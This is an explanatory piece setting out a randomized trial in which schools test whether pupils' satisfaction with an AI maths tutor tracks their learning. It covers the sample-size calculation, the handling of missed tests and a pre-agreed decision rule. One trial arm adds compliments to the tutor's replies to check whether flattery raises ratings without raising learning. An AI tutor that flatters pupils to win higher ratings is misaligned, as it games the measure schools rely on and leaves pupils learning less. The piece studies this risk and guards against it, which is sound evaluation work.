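Suppose a group of schools uses an AI maths tutor and has been choosing updates by pupils' satisfaction. The schools want to know whether to adopt a new version, and whether satisfaction is a good way to choose. They write down the claim they are testing, that a version pupils rate higher also teaches them more.

They randomly assign pupils to the current version, the new version, or the current version with compliments added. Pupils don't know which one they have. The developer makes no changes during the trial, so the current version also serves as a frozen reference model. At the end, the schools explain the compliments to the pupils who received them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) similarly told participants that their chatbot had been set up to be sycophantic.

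Pupils take a maths test, use the tutor for four weeks, and take another test two weeks later without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that cover only what AI makes easier, so the second test includes unfamiliar kinds of problem. Markers don't know which version each pupil used. Pupils rate their satisfaction at the end of the four weeks, just before the second test, and after seeing their marks. The schools compare the first rating with learning because it is the one they have been using.

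**Sample size.** The schools want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in learning of $d = 0.25$ standard deviations. *StudentBench* (2026) used the same figure as its limit for treating AI and human tutoring as equivalent. If first and second test scores correlate at $\rho = 0.6$, adjusting for the first test reduces the number of pupils needed in each group to

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2(1-\rho^2)}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.64}{0.0625} \approx 161.$$

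Some pupils will miss the second test. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of an AI science tutor, 30.7 percent of pupils missed theirs. If the same share miss it here, the schools need 233 pupils per group, or 699 in all. They should try to test everyone, including pupils who stopped using the tutor, because missing results from those who disliked it could make a bad version look good.

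Even this many pupils may be too few. The science tutor beat ordinary revision by 0.33 standard deviations, and two versions of one tutor will probably differ by less. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports an exploratory trial with 165 students. Split into two equal groups, a trial of that size could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.35 standard deviations under the same assumptions.

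Before the trial starts, the schools agree on a decision rule in case the satisfaction and learning results favour different versions. Otherwise they could pick whichever result supported the version they already liked.

| 95% interval for the new version's effect on learning | Pupils clearly more satisfied | Pupils clearly less satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Adopt | Adopt if pupils use it as much as the current version |
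| Includes zero and stays above −0.25 | Adopt for the experience, without claiming better learning | Keep the current version |
| Includes zero and reaches −0.25 or below | Collect more data | Keep the current version |
| Entirely below zero | Reject | Reject |

If satisfaction doesn't clearly differ, they adopt the new version only if the interval for learning is entirely above zero. The limit of −0.25 is a value judgement. A loss of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 40th percentile, and schools that find this unacceptable need a stricter limit and a larger trial.

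*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found better learning but no detectable change in satisfaction. The estimated change in satisfaction for individual students was −0.11 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.10. Someone who judged the AI by satisfaction alone would have seen no reason to adopt it. But the ratings came from end-of-term evaluations of the course or instructor, so they may have been too broad to reflect what students thought of the AI.

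The schools decide separately whether to keep using satisfaction to choose updates. They stop using it if the new version is clearly more satisfying but clearly worse for learning. They also stop if compliments raise satisfaction without improving learning, unless the 95 percent interval for the rise in satisfaction stays below 0.25 standard deviations. With 233 ratings per group, they can estimate that rise to within about 0.18 standard deviations.

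Passing both checks once isn't enough to show that satisfaction can replace the maths test. The schools should record satisfaction and test results for each major update and count how often the version with higher satisfaction also teaches more. Until they have a long enough record, they can use low ratings to find lessons that need attention, but should choose versions by what pupils learn.
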